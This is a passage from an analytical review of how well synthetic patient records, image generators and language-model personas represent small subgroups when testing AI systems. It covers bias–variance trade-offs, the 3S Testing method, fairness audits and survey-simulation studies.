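Which subgroups are under-represented depends on the generator as well as the source data. In *MedEqualizer*, Salarian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted three GANs to the same Boston records and compared subgroups defined by age, sex, race and whether the patient died. With each generator, 21 to 25 subgroups were highly under-represented and only 22 to 31 had about the right share. Asian patients over 65 who died were far too rare in the output of one generator, MedGAN, whereas CTGAN's output had too many Asian patients who died at nearly every age. A tester therefore can't assume that a minority in the source data will be under-represented in the synthetic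 data.

Some of these disparities are probably noise, because many of the subgroups are tiny. If a subgroup would be expected to have ten synthetic members, chance alone would put it in one of the two extreme categories about 43% of the time. Chance is much less likely to explain the shortage of Black patients that Bhanot and colleagues found in all age groups up to 80.

### Extreme values

A generator can produce the right number of patients with each disease and still smooth away a single extreme measurement that makes a patient unusual. In *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 5,831 people in rural Korea, of whom 185 had diabetes and 48 had had a stroke. They compared a variational autoencoder with CTGAN, keeping the share of people with each disease in the synthetic data the same as in the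 real data.

The autoencoder reproduced the correlations between variables better than CTGAN, scoring 0.794 out of 1 against 0.667, but it lost many of the extreme values. Skewness is 0 for a symmetric distribution and rises when a few values lie far above the rest. For GGT, a liver enzyme, it fell from 7.70 in the real data to 1.65 in the autoencoder's output. CTGAN preserved the skewness of such measurements more closely, though its results varied more between runs. Choosing the generator with the better correlations would therefore have removed many of the people with very high enzyme levels, for whom a liver test matters most.

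The same problem appears in cost data. In *Distributional fidelity of synthetic German claims data under real world study designs* (2026), the 99th percentile of drug costs in the synthetic data, which only the most expensive 1% of patients exceed, ranged from 21% to 113% of the reference value. In one comparison, the average costs were almost equal, at €1,116 and €1,114, but the two distributions scored only 0.40 for similarity, where 1 means identical. All the generators did worse when the study was restricted to people with lupus, an uncommon autoimmune disease.

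### Illnesses that occur together

Matching the prevalence of each illness does not show whether synthetic records combine illnesses as real ones do. A baseline in *Generating Synthetic Electronic Health Record Data* (2024) assigned diagnoses at random according to their prevalence, and it matched the real prevalence almost perfectly.

Josling and colleagues also compared how often pairs of diagnoses occurred in the same visit or in consecutive visits, and examined specific sequences of illnesses. The real and synthetic pair frequencies were very highly correlated, but as with prevalence, common pairs can dominate such a correlation. In the real Queensland data, about 15% of patients with a previous complication of diabetes were later diagnosed with hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), compared with about 10% in the synthetic data. Hypoglycaemia was very rare among other patients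 in both datasets, so the synthetic data reproduced the link but weakened it by about a third.

Josling and colleagues measured pairs of illnesses, not triples, as did Ortuño and colleagues. The 80 conditions in the diabetes cohort form 3,160 pairs but 82,160 triples, and most triples are rare even if their components are common. If three conditions each affect 5% of patients and occur independently, only about 114 people in the Andalusian cohort would have all three. As the example of the dangerous drug and kidney disease showed, a generator can match every pair and still misrepresent what happens to people with a particular combination.

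### Synthea and published statistics

Because Synthea has no source records, researchers compare its output with published statistics instead. According to *Analyzing Medical Research Results Based on Synthetic Data*, an early comparison for type 2 diabetes found errors in age at diagnosis, prevalence by racial group, rates of other illnesses, and survival.

Chen and colleagues' comparison with Massachusetts suggests that Synthea's main weakness was in outcomes after treatment. Among 409 synthetic patients admitted to hospital with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease, 0.7% died within 30 days, compared with 7% of real patients. Under a looser definition of which patients counted, the synthetic rate rose to around 5%. None of the 207 synthetic patients who had a joint replacement in the year studied had complications. This is unlikely to be chance, because about six would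 have had complications at the real rate, and the probability of none is roughly 0.2%.

Some of the missing patients were common in real life. None of Synthea's 241,311 synthetic adults with high blood pressure got it under control, whereas about three-quarters of real patients in Massachusetts did. Synthea modelled a typical course of care and left out much of the variation in how patients fare afterwards. A tool that advises doctors when to stop increasing a patient's dose could not have been tested on any successfully treated patients in this data.

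These figures describe versions of Synthea from several years ago, and there is less evidence on current ones. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) generated 11,481 patients with version 4.0.0 and found that 56.8% of their diagnosis codes came from a chapter covering general health status and contact with health services, not diseases. It compared these patients with a benchmark made from medical teaching cases, so the figure doesn't show that Synthea's rates are wrong. But it does make the number of diagnoses in a Synthea population a poor guide to how much illness the population contains. Developers still build tests on Synthea patients. *Improving the Realism of Synthetic Clinical Benchmarks Under Utility Constraints* (2026) describes one such benchmark and warns that its synthetic origin can reduce variety, simplify the pattern of missing data and make demographic fields too clean.

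A synthetic population built around a rare disease will include patients with that disease, but their attributes may not be combined realistically. *Synthetic datasets for open software development in rare disease research* used public statistics to generate synthetic versions of the entire US patient populations for three rare diseases. It omitted some relationships between those statistics, such as the one between race and state of residence.

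### How distorted records affect a test

These comparisons show that a test's inputs can be wrong. Whether its result is also wrong depends on which property is wrong and whether the tool relies on it. For example, a tool that gives everyone with a previous diabetic complication a 10% risk of hypoglycaemia would look right on average when tested on Josling and colleagues' synthetic patients, but it would underestimate the risk for real patients by a third. The same error in the synthetic data would not affect a test of a tool that reads chest X-rays.

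Most of the studies that went beyond comparing records trained models on synthetic patients and tested them on real ones, which is the reverse of testing on synthetic patients. Ortuño and colleagues found that a model trained on synthetic patients predicted kidney disease with an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.73 for a model trained on real patients. Errors in rare conditions evidently did little to lower that average. In a study by Kim and colleagues, a model trained on real records detected none of the strokes in the test data, while one trained on CTGAN's records detected 20%. However, the second model flagged about a tenth of all patients, so flagging the same number at random would have detected about 10% of the strokes, and each test set contained only about five strokes. Neither result shows whether testing a finished tool on synthetic patients would give the same result as testing it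 on real ones.

### How often studies check subgroups

*Translation readiness of model-based synthetic tabular data in healthcare* (Castagno, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies that generated synthetic patient records and applied them to a clinical problem. Six reported explicit subgroup results or fairness measures, eight discussed subgroups or fairness or addressed them indirectly, and 23 did not assess them. The review counted any explicit subgroup or fairness measure, so it doesn't show how many studies checked rare diseases.

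A missing subgroup check doesn't show that the synthetic data were defective. More than half of the studies used synthetic data mainly to enlarge a training set, where errors in a small group may matter less than they would in a test. The review also excluded preprints and covered only two medical databases, so it missed work such as that of Salarian and colleagues. But the studies lacked other checks too. In 34 of the 37, the researchers validated their results only internally, without an independent dataset, and none tested a tool in routine care. Castagno and colleagues also went back through the 500 records they had screened and found no study that had re-evaluated a published synthetic health dataset against outside data.

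## Experiments that check a synthetic test's verdict against a larger real test

To check whether a synthetic test gives the right result for a finished system, which comparing records cannot show, researchers run the same model on three sets of cases. These are a synthetic population, a small real test set like the one a developer would have, and a much larger real set that serves as the reference. The researchers then check whether the synthetic result or the small real result is closer to the reference result. For small groups, the synthetic result has often been closer, and this is the best evidence in favour of synthetic testing.

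### Bias and variance

In the earlier example, a real test on 2,000 users includes about 20 members of a group for which the system fails 30% of the time. About one such test in nine would show three or fewer failures in that group, a failure rate of at most 15%. A synthetic test with thousands of group members avoids this noise, but its estimate may be consistently wrong.

Expected squared error puts both problems on one scale. If $r$ is the true failure rate and $\hat r$ the measured one, then

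$$E\left[(\hat r - r)^2\right] = \left(E[\hat r] - r\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat r)$$

The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. A random sample of $n$ real members has no bias and a variance of $r(1-r)/n$. A synthetic test has a bias $b$ that stays the same however many members the generator produces. It also has some variance, because a generator fitted to a different sample would produce a different population. Ignoring that variance, the real test wins once it has more than $r(1-r)/b^2$ members. For a true failure rate of 30%, this gives:

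| Bias of the synthetic test | Real members needed to match it |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 525 |
| 5 points | 84 |
| 10 points | 21 |
| 14 points | 11 |
| 20 points | 5 |

A synthetic test that is off by 5 points is more accurate than a real test with 20 members of the subgroup, but one that shows a failure rate of 16% instead of 30% is less accurate than a real test with a dozen.

Squared error penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the failure rate equally, but a safety tester should worry more about underestimates. Noise in a real test can push the measured failure rate up or down, whereas a generator that fills in a group's details from the majority tends to make the system look safer for that group than it is.

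### 3S Testing

van Breugel and colleagues turned this trade-off into a method called 3S Testing, short for "synthetic data for subgroup and shift testing". It works as follows:

1. Fit a conditional generator, meaning one that can produce records for a requested group, to the real test set. They used CTGAN.
2. Generate many members of the group.
3. Run the model on them and calculate its accuracy.
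4. If an interval is needed, repeat this with several generators that start from different random settings. The estimate is the mean of the results, and the interval extends two standard deviations either side.

The synthetic records contain no new information, but they draw on the whole dataset, not just the small group's records. If education affects income in much the same way for all racial groups, the generator can learn that effect from all the records and use the small group's few records only to learn how that group differs.

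van Breugel and colleagues tried the method on five datasets, covering American incomes, Brazilian Covid-19 patients, seriously ill hospital patients, bank data and drug use. They divided the data in the proportions of 8,400 records to train a model, 2,100 to test it and 19,600 for the reference, and repeated the experiment with ten different test sets. They compared 3S with simply using the real test set and with model-based metrics, an existing method that models the distribution of the tested model's scores. For small groups, 3S generally came closest to the reference.

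They give the most detailed figures for a variant of the experiment on the income data, in which they fitted the generator to the model's training records instead of its test set. The table shows how far each method was from the reference, in percentage points, averaged over seven types of model:

| Racial group's share of the data | Real test set | Synthetic test set | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
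| 86% | 3.5 | 6.6 | 2.9 |
| 9% | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| 3% | 6.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 7.8 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 1% | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

For the three smallest groups, the synthetic test was more accurate in 18 of 21 comparisons. For the two largest, the real test was more accurate in 10 of 14. The trade-off predicts this pattern. The real test's errors for the 1% groups are about as large as expected from chance, since each group had only about 21 members in the test set.

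A 1% group has about 200 members in the reference, so at an accuracy of 85% the reference would typically be off by about 2 points. This error makes the narrow win in the last row unconvincing, but it can't account for the 5-point difference in the row above.

The result also depends heavily on the generator. In another experiment on the same five groups, CTGAN's error was about 1 point for each of the 1% groups but 17.6 points for the 9% group. A real sample of about 190 people from that group would usually be off by only two or three points. Two other generators, a normalizing flow and a variational autoencoder, were off by 16 to 38 points for every group. van Breugel and colleagues recommend choosing the generator whose output is statistically closest to held-out real data, and CTGAN was the best of the three by that measure. But the measure covers the whole dataset, so it would not have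 revealed the large error for the 9% group.

Intervals are meant to protect users from such errors. Over 20 random splits of the data, ensembles of five or ten generators produced narrower intervals than resampling the real test set did, and these contained the reference value more often. However, an ensemble measures only how much its generators' estimates differ. Ten tree-based generators like the one in the earlier drug example would all estimate the complication rate at about 11% instead of 30%, so their interval would be narrow and wrong. For groups with fewer than ten real members, the estimates did differ, and the intervals were 10 to 20 points wide. In such cases, van Breugel and colleagues advise collecting more data.

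Results for combinations of two attributes, such as race and sex, are harder to interpret. The average error was 11.9 points with 3S and 20.3 points with the real test set. But van Breugel and colleagues left out the rarest combinations, those with fewer than 100 real cases. With 100 or more cases, sampling noise would produce an average error of at most 4 points, so most of the real test's error must have another cause.

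With 3S, a tester can pick one person instead of a named group and generate records similar to that person's. This might help with groups that nobody has labelled, but the tester has to know which person to start from. In a trial with ten randomly chosen people, the average error was 8 to 9 points, compared with 15 to 18 points when van Breugel and colleagues used the most similar real records. The worst errors were still between 26 and 50 points.

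### A 2026 audit of chest scans

Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, ran a similar comparison on images. They tested a model that detects COVID-19 in slices, the cross-sectional images that make up a chest CT scan. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, a general image generator, to produce slices from a short description of a patient's age, sex and diagnosis. Their reference test had 71,037 real slices and their small real test had 16,761. The synthetic test matched the reference in size and mix of ages, sexes and diagnoses. They divided patients into ten groups by sex and age, and averaged the results over five training runs of the model and five synthetic test sets.

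They scored the model with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Here $TP$ and $TN$ are the numbers of slices that the model correctly labels as positive and negative, and $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers that it wrongly labels so. A perfect model scores 1 and a guessing model scores about 0. The table shows the average absolute difference from the reference score:

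| Group's size in the small real test | Synthetic test | Small real test |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,500 slices | 0.081 | 0.183 |
| 1,500 slices or more | 0.178 | 0.070 |

Ibrahim and colleagues call these differences bias, but the differences for the small real test also include sampling noise. F1, another common score, showed the same reversal between small and large groups.

The synthetic test was even better at ranking the groups. It ranked the only seven groups with enough data for this comparison in the same order as the reference, for both MCC and recall (the share of COVID-19 slices that the model detects). A random ordering would have a one in 5,040 chance of matching. The small real test's rank correlation with the reference was 0.61 for MCC, where 1 means an identical order.

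These results are encouraging, but the slice counts make the groups look bigger than they are. The reference slices came from 746 patients and the small real test's slices from 187, so each patient contributed about 90 to 95 slices, and slices from the same patient tend to resemble one another. A group with 1,500 slices represents about 17 people. The small real test had fewer than 200 slices each for women over 80 and for girls and women under 20. That is roughly two patients per group, so the reference would have about nine. For the under-20 group, the synthetic test's F1 score was within 0.002 of the reference, while the small real test's score differed by 0.114. With so few patients in the reference, agreement as close as the synthetic test's must be partly luck.

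The comparison also gave the synthetic test an advantage. Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on 644 patients. They then pooled those patients with 289 others, chosen to include more people from the rarer groups, and divided the pool into the reference and the small real test. At least 457 of the 746 reference patients must therefore have been in the generator's training data, whereas the small real test shared no patients with the reference. The generator's overlap with the reference may be lower in the rarest groups, because the 289 additional patients were not in its training data.

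A hospital with only 187 labelled patients could not train this generator. If it had the 644 patients needed, it could test the model on them directly, provided it had not trained the model on them. Ibrahim and colleagues did not make the fairest comparison, which would be between the synthetic test and a real test on the same 644 patients. The main experiment on 3S was a harder test of the method, because its generator was trained only on the small test set.

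It is also unclear how well the synthetic patients represent their intended groups. A separate model that estimates age recognised the intended age group in only 37% of the images in the reference-sized synthetic test, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five groups. Without the same figure for real scans, one can't tell whether the generator failed to reproduce the intended age or age is hard to see in a slice.

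The generator's errors were twice as large for the larger groups as for the small ones, even though it had more examples of the larger groups to learn from and should have made smaller errors on them. With so few groups, this could be chance. Still, a tester cannot check the generator on large groups, where real data is plentiful, and assume that its errors will be similar for small groups.

The overall scores showed little of this. When Ibrahim and colleagues compared the small real test with a synthetic test of the same size, the AUCs were 0.9996 and 0.9985, and the MCCs differed by 0.035. The gap in MCC depended partly on the cut-off for classifying a slice as positive. They recommend setting the cut-off on real data, since tuning it on synthetic data would hide some of the difference. They used one generator and one dataset, and say the 1,500-slice boundary needs recalculating for any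 other generator.

### Fairness audits on synthetic data

Auditors often want to know how much a model's results differ between groups, as well as how well it does for one group. In *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, Yuan and Wang (2025) propose that an auditor fit a generator to the real data with differential privacy, then delete the real data and use synthetic records for all later audits. They used a tree-based generator from the same family as MST and compared men with women in three datasets, on incomes, reoffending and diabetes. For each model, they calculated six measures of disparity on the real data and on 100 synthetic datasets.

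The average error was below 0.1 for every model, and Yuan and Wang conclude that synthetic data generally preserves fairness properties with reasonable accuracy. But 0.1 is not small compared with the disparities that an auditor is looking for. A useful comparison is an imaginary auditor who looks at no data and always reports a disparity of zero. That auditor's average error equals the average real disparity:

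| Data and model | Average error of the synthetic audit | Average error of always reporting zero |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes, random forest | 0.078 | 0.092 |
| Incomes, logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 |
| Incomes, nearest neighbours | 0.095 | 0.111 |
| Reoffending, random forest | 0.073 | 0.087 |
| Diabetes, random forest | 0.008 | 0.011 |

In the real income data, the random forest predicted a high income for men more often than for women, by 19 percentage points. In the synthetic data, the gap was 1 point. Across all five models, 12 of the 30 real disparities were larger than 0.1, but none of the synthetic ones were, so an auditor who used 0.1 as the threshold for concern would have missed all 12.

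Scarcity does not explain this, because women are not a rare subgroup and the income data alone covers about 30,000 people. A likelier cause is that the tree leaves out weaker routes by which sex affects the outcome, with privacy noise adding to the error. Yuan and Wang found that results improved when they made the generator preserve the direct link between sex and the outcome. An auditor can do this only for a disparity chosen in advance.

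Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, address a different problem, which is that many companies don't record their customers' race. Suppose a bank knows its customers' savings, occupations and loan outcomes, and a census gives the racial make-up of each occupation. Their simplest method combines the two:

$$p(\text{loan}, \text{savings}, \text{occupation}, \text{race}) = p(\text{occupation})\; p(\text{loan}, \text{savings} \mid \text{occupation})\; p(\text{race} \mid \text{occupation})$$

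This assumes that race has no connection with savings or loan outcomes among people in the same occupation. If white nurses have more savings than black nurses, the synthetic population will not show it, and an audit will miss any unfairness that results.

Ramineni and colleagues simulated this situation by splitting complete datasets in two. For race in the reoffending data, the synthetic results were close to the real ones. The average odds difference, which averages the gaps between two groups in true and false positive rates, was off by at most 0.039, and by almost nothing with the best method. The errors were much larger for age in the German credit data, their smallest dataset. The average odds difference was off by 0.106 to 0.150, and disparate impact, the ratio of the two groups' approval rates, was off by 0.170 to 0.218.

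Some of the methods did worse than a baseline that treated all attributes as unrelated, which was off by 0.139 and 0.195 on those two measures. The comparison group, people aged 25 or under, made up 19% of 1,000 records, which leaves about 57 people in the real test set. Part of the apparent error may therefore be noise in the real result. The experiment also provides little evidence about rarer groups, because it reduced race to two categories in both datasets that record it. In the income data, everyone who was not white counted as one group.

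### Training and testing with the same generator

In all these experiments, the researchers trained the tested model on real data. A company without access to real records might train its model on synthetic data too, then test it on other records from the same generator. Van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar (2023) found in *Synthetic Data, Real Errors* that this can make a model look much better than it is. If the generator wrongly links two attributes, the model learns the false link in training and scores well on test records that contain the same link.

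Across five datasets, models scored an average of 0.841 on synthetic tests but only 0.738 on real data. On an artificial dataset of points arranged in circles, the average synthetic score was 0.819, while the real score was 0.508, about what guessing would give. However, the synthetic test gave too low a score for Covid-19 patients and was almost exactly right for incomes.

The error can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. On prostate cancer data, logistic regression ranked first of seven model types when tested on real patients, and XGBoost, a more complex method, ranked fourth. On synthetic patients, the two swapped places. Complex models are better at learning a generator's mistakes along with the real patterns.

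A partial solution is to train several generators and test each model on data from generators other than the one that supplied its training data. This brought the average score down to between 0.711 and 0.724, slightly below the real 0.738, and ranked the seven types of model correctly. It works because generators with different random starts tend to make different mistakes. But they all learn from the same real records, and generators of the same type may share some errors. If every generator gives a rare group the majority's symptoms, a model that has learned those symptoms will pass every test.

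### When a synthetic test is the better choice

The experiments on incomes and chest scans both suggest that synthetic tests do better below a certain group size, but that size differs greatly between them. In the income data, the synthetic test was usually better for groups with about 60 or fewer real members in the test set, and usually worse for a group with about 190. For the scans, the threshold was around 17 patients. Neither result gives a general threshold, because the right one depends on the generator's bias.

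The bias should be small when a few examples are enough for the generator to learn how a group differs from everyone else, and when the system fails for reasons that also apply to other people. Suppose a model is less accurate for people with irregular incomes, and a small ethnic group includes many such people. A generator can learn the effect of irregular income from the whole population, so a synthetic test may measure the group's failure rate well. If the model instead fails because an illness looks different in that group, data from other people won't show the difference, and a generator that relies on that data will hide the failure.

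A tester usually can't confirm which situation applies. In *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) conclude that synthetic data can reduce the expected squared error when estimating quantities such as a treatment effect, if the generator is good enough, but that nobody can verify the improvement without knowing the true value. The paper doesn't cover the use of simulated data to evaluate models, but its argument applies there too, because a group's failure rate is also an unknown quantity that a tester estimates from a sample. Measuring a synthetic test's bias to within about 3 percentage points would take some 230 real members of a group with a 30% failure rate. A tester who had them could measure the failure rate directly with the same precision.

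Kulynych and colleagues also warn that ordinary statistical formulas give misleading intervals when researchers treat synthetic records as real ones. Suppose a tester pools 20 real members of the group, of whom 30% experience a failure, with 980 synthetic members, of whom 16% do. The combined failure rate is 16.3%, with a usual 95% interval of 14.0% to 18.6%, far below the true rate of 30%. Methods that correct for this exist for only some kinds of estimate.

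A synthetic test can still be useful without a reliable failure rate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using it to identify which groups deserve attention, since it ranked the groups so well. A developer with a limited budget could then collect real cases from the worst-ranked groups. A wrong ranking would waste some money, but that does less harm than declaring a group safe because of its synthetic score. However, if the generator made a group resemble the majority, that group would rank well and the developer would have no reason to look at it.

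None of these experiments could assess a group with no members in the source data, because such a group has no real cases to compare with. As Kulynych and colleagues point out, a generator fitted to a dataset can't add information about people whom the dataset leaves out. Information from outside the dataset can sometimes help. In one experiment with 3S, van Breugel and colleagues predicted how well models trained on American prostate cancer patients would do on British ones. They took the British values for a few attributes and let a generator trained on American patients fill in the rest. Their predictions were off by an average of 2.3 percentage points, compared with 25.8 points when they simply tested the models on American patients. The method assumed that the remaining attributes were related to the known ones in the same way in both countries. By checking against real British patients,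 they found that this assumption failed when they knew only one attribute.

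## Survey comparisons: how simulated people answer for different groups

Surveys are convenient for checking simulated people against real ones because tens of thousands of real answers already exist, and researchers can break them down by group. Researchers give a language model a persona, such as a 40-year-old conservative woman with a college degree, and ask it the same questions. Some studies find that simulated members of different groups are too similar, and others find that they differ too much. Too much similarity can hide a system's failures on a small group, while exaggerated differences may produce failures that the group's real members never experience.

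### Four models against a lookup table

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested two Claude models (Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6) and two Llama models (with 8 and 70 billion parameters). It used ten questions from the General Social Survey, which covers American attitudes, and 16 from the World Values Survey, with data from 63 countries. For each question, it gave the models the demographic details of about 100 real respondents. One prompt asked for the single answer the respondent would give, and another asked for the probability of each possible answer.

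They compared the models with a lookup table built from other respondents to the same surveys. Given someone's demographic details, the table returns the most common answer among real people who share them. If it has no such people, it uses a broader group. The figures below are the share of individual answers that each method predicted correctly:

| | American attitudes | Values in 63 countries |
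|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% |
| Best model, single answer | 58.7% | 24.9% |
| Best model, probabilities | 58.9% | 27.7% |

No model beat the table on either survey, but the models reproduced the overall spread of answers well when asked for probabilities. On the American questions, the divergence between simulated and real distributions was 0.011 to 0.023, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 is the maximum. As with the synthetic patients, a good overall match is weak evidence that the individuals are simulated accurately.

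However, a tester needs simulated users whose answers vary as the real group's do, and accuracy at predicting individuals doesn't quite measure that. If 60% of a group say yes, a predictor that always answers yes is right 60% of the time. A simulator that says yes for a random 60% of members and no for the rest is right only 52% of the time, but it makes a better test population because it includes the minority who say no. The lookup table would be a poor source of simulated users because it would give everyone with the same profile the same answer.

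### The stereotyping index

Chen and colleagues also measured how strongly group membership predicts a person's answer. They code the answers as numbers and calculate the share of the variation that lies between groups:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar y_g - \bar y)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is person $i$'s answer, $\bar y_g$ is the average answer in group $g$, $n_g$ is the number of people in that group, and $\bar y$ is the overall average. The result is 0 if all groups have the same average, and 1 if the groups differ but everyone within a group gives the same answer. The stereotyping index is the simulated value minus the real one:

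$$\Delta\eta^2 = \eta^2_{\text{model}} - \eta^2_{\text{human}}$$

A positive index means that simulated people's answers depend too much on their group. The most striking case is confidence in banks. Chen and colleagues sorted real Americans into seven political categories. In the least confident category, 13% of people expressed "a great deal" of confidence, compared with 24% in the most confident, so political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in answers. In the simulated answers, they explain up to 67%. For attitudes to gender roles, political views explain about 10% of the variation in real answers and 60% to 69% in simulated ones.

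Those are extreme cases. The median index on the American questions was between 0.03 and 0.10, depending on the model and prompt. Some of the index could be due to chance, because Chen and colleagues calculated the real value from the full survey and the simulated value from only about 100 personas per question. With 100 people in seven categories, $\eta^2$ would average about 6% even if politics had no effect on their answers.

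The single-answer prompt probably raises the index too. It asks for a prediction, and the best prediction is the same for everyone with the same profile, so even a perfect predictor would appear to stereotype. But the index was also positive for every model when the prompt asked for probabilities, so the wording isn't the whole explanation. Sonnet 4.6, the more capable model, had a higher median index than the smaller Haiku 4.5 on both surveys and with both prompts.

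### Wrong segments and invented splits

A company might use simulated people to find out which group holds the strongest view, so Chen and colleagues checked how often this gives the wrong answer. For each question and demographic attribute, they compared the groups' shares of answers at the high end of the scale. With Sonnet 4.6 and single answers, the wrong group came out highest in 50% of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. The simulated gap between the highest and lowest groups was typically 2.3 times the real gap for American questions and 2.5 times for international ones.

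A split between groups counted as invented if the real gap was at most 10 percentage points and the simulated gap was at least 25. Invented splits appeared in 28% of the international comparisons with Sonnet 4.6, and in up to 41% with other models. For example, people with different levels of education differed by under 5 points on whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for everyone, but the simulated gap was 74 points.

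Small samples may also inflate these rates. If seven groups each had 14 simulated members and the same 20% chance of a high answer, the gap between the highest and lowest group would still average nearly 30 points. Choosing the wrong group also matters little when the groups are nearly the same. But chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 74 points. The errors are a reason not to rely on simulated people to decide which groups need a closer look. The chest-scan generator in the previous section ranked groups much more reliably, but it had learned from scans of hundreds of real patients.

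### Groups that become too similar

Earlier researchers worried more about the opposite error. *AI-generated survey data*, a summary of this research, reports that votes Argyle and colleagues simulated with GPT-3 in 2023 correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with real American votes, although the method failed for independents. The summary also covers two studies with less favourable results. Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that every demographic group they examined was more representative of the public than any language model was. In 2024, Bisbee and colleagues used ChatGPT to simulate feelings about social and political groups, and 48% of the statistical relationships they estimated from its answers were wrong. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson warned in 2025 that language models make members of an identity group seem more alike than they are.

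Nielsen Norman Group's *Synthetic Users vs. Human Respondents* (October 2026) shows how this can hide a difference between groups. The firm, which researches product design, asked 604 technology and design professionals to name the field that studies people's needs and turns the findings into recommendations for products. It then asked 120 simulated professionals on a commercial platform the same question. Terms related to "UX" (user experience) dominated both surveys. About 70% of the real respondents and 84% of the simulated ones used such a term.

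Real and simulated product managers differed much more. Only 44% of the real ones used a UX term, compared with 93% of the simulated ones. That put real product managers 26 points below the overall figure for real people, and simulated ones 9 points above the overall figure for simulated people. Anyone relying on the simulation would have concluded that product managers favour the term more than their colleagues do.

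Some of the difference may come from the method. The platform simulates interviews, so its answers were often longer, and the researchers counted every term in each answer. The simulated answers contained only about a dozen different labels, compared with more than 50 in the real ones, but the real survey had five times as many people, so it would be expected to produce more labels. However, Nielsen Norman Group recruited some of the real respondents through its own channels, and those people probably know the term better than most. The simulated figures may therefore be even further from those of the whole profession.

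### One cause, two opposite errors

A simulation can exaggerate one difference and erase another for the same reason. Suppose a model gives every member of a group that group's most common answer:

| | Group A says yes | Group B says yes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question, real | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| First question, simulated | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Second question, real | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
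| Second question, simulated | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The simulated answers show no disagreement within groups on either question. The gap between groups grows when their majorities differ and vanishes when they share the same majority. If the groups are equal in size, group membership explains 4% of the variation in the real answers to the first question and all of the variation in the simulated ones.

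Real models rarely go this far, but mode collapse pushes them in this direction. The product managers fit the pattern if UX, at 44%, was still their most common answer. This is plausible because the rest had dozens of alternatives. The Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) reports both effects in the same experiment. The simulated respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups, and on some questions nearly all of them gave the same answer.

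For rare subgroups, the loss of variety within groups may matter more than the gaps between groups. Real data on conservatives is plentiful, so a tester can notice when simulated conservatives look like caricatures. It is harder to notice that atypical conservatives are missing, because people who are unusual for their group often have no separate label.

### Readers with less education

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*, studied a task closer to testing a product. A hospital that uses AI to write discharge summaries might ask simulated patients whether they understand the summaries. Ma and colleagues gave four real summaries and ten questions to 99 people recruited online, each of whom read three summaries. They then had GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 answer as patients of different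 ages, sexes, ethnicities and levels of education.

On the factual questions, all four models matched people without a college degree less well than people with one. Ma and colleagues measured the distance between the most common simulated answer and the most common real answer, in steps along the list of options. The average distance was 0.03 to 0.19 steps larger for people without a degree, depending on the model. With 32 questions, a difference of 0.03 amounts to one step on one question.

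This is weak evidence that the models are worse at simulating less educated people. When Ma and colleagues split each group of real people in half and compared the halves, the distance was 0.44 for the less educated group and 0.36 for the other. Less educated readers were harder to match even with people from their own group, and the difference of 0.08 is close to the models' average difference of 0.095. On a measure that uses all the answers instead of only the most common one, two of the four models were slightly closer to the less educated group.

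The evidence is stronger for questions about how clear the summary seemed, at least with Sonnet 4.5. Its answers were 1.63 steps from those of less educated readers and 0.75 from those of graduates. On three of the four documents, the less educated readers most often called the summary very clear, while the simulated ones chose less favourable answers. This is a wrong stereotype and not just a loss of variety, because repeating the group's most common answer would have given the right result. GPT-5.2 showed no such bias, and its answers were slightly closer to those of the less educated readers than to those of graduates.

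The wording of the persona may be part of the problem. The prompt described people as having a "low education level", although all but eight of the 48 real people in that group had finished high school and a quarter had attended some college. The study therefore provides very little evidence about readers with hardly any schooling, who are the most likely to struggle with a hospital document.

All the models also answered "I don't know" and "Not provided" too rarely. On three of the summaries, 54% to 87% of people chose one of those two answers, while Sonnet 4.5 almost always indicated that it could identify facts such as the diagnosis. Ma and colleagues suggest that the model could find information that ordinary readers missed. They also attribute the difference partly to the prompt, which required a single letter and no explanation, although both answers were among the options.

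In a follow-up on how clear one long, difficult summary seemed, 23% of people's answers were the third or fourth option, but Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 never chose those, whether or not they explained their reasoning first. The choice of model made a larger difference than explaining first. On questions about whether the document gave certain information, Opus 4.6's most common answer matched the most common human answer 83% of the time, compared with 24% for Sonnet 4.5.

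Uncertain answers are scarce in simulated political polls as well as in medical texts. *Your Polls on ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) found that simulated voters almost never said "don't know" in a political poll, although about 3% of real people did. People who are unsure are a rare subgroup that would clearly interest a developer.

### Small groups and digital twins

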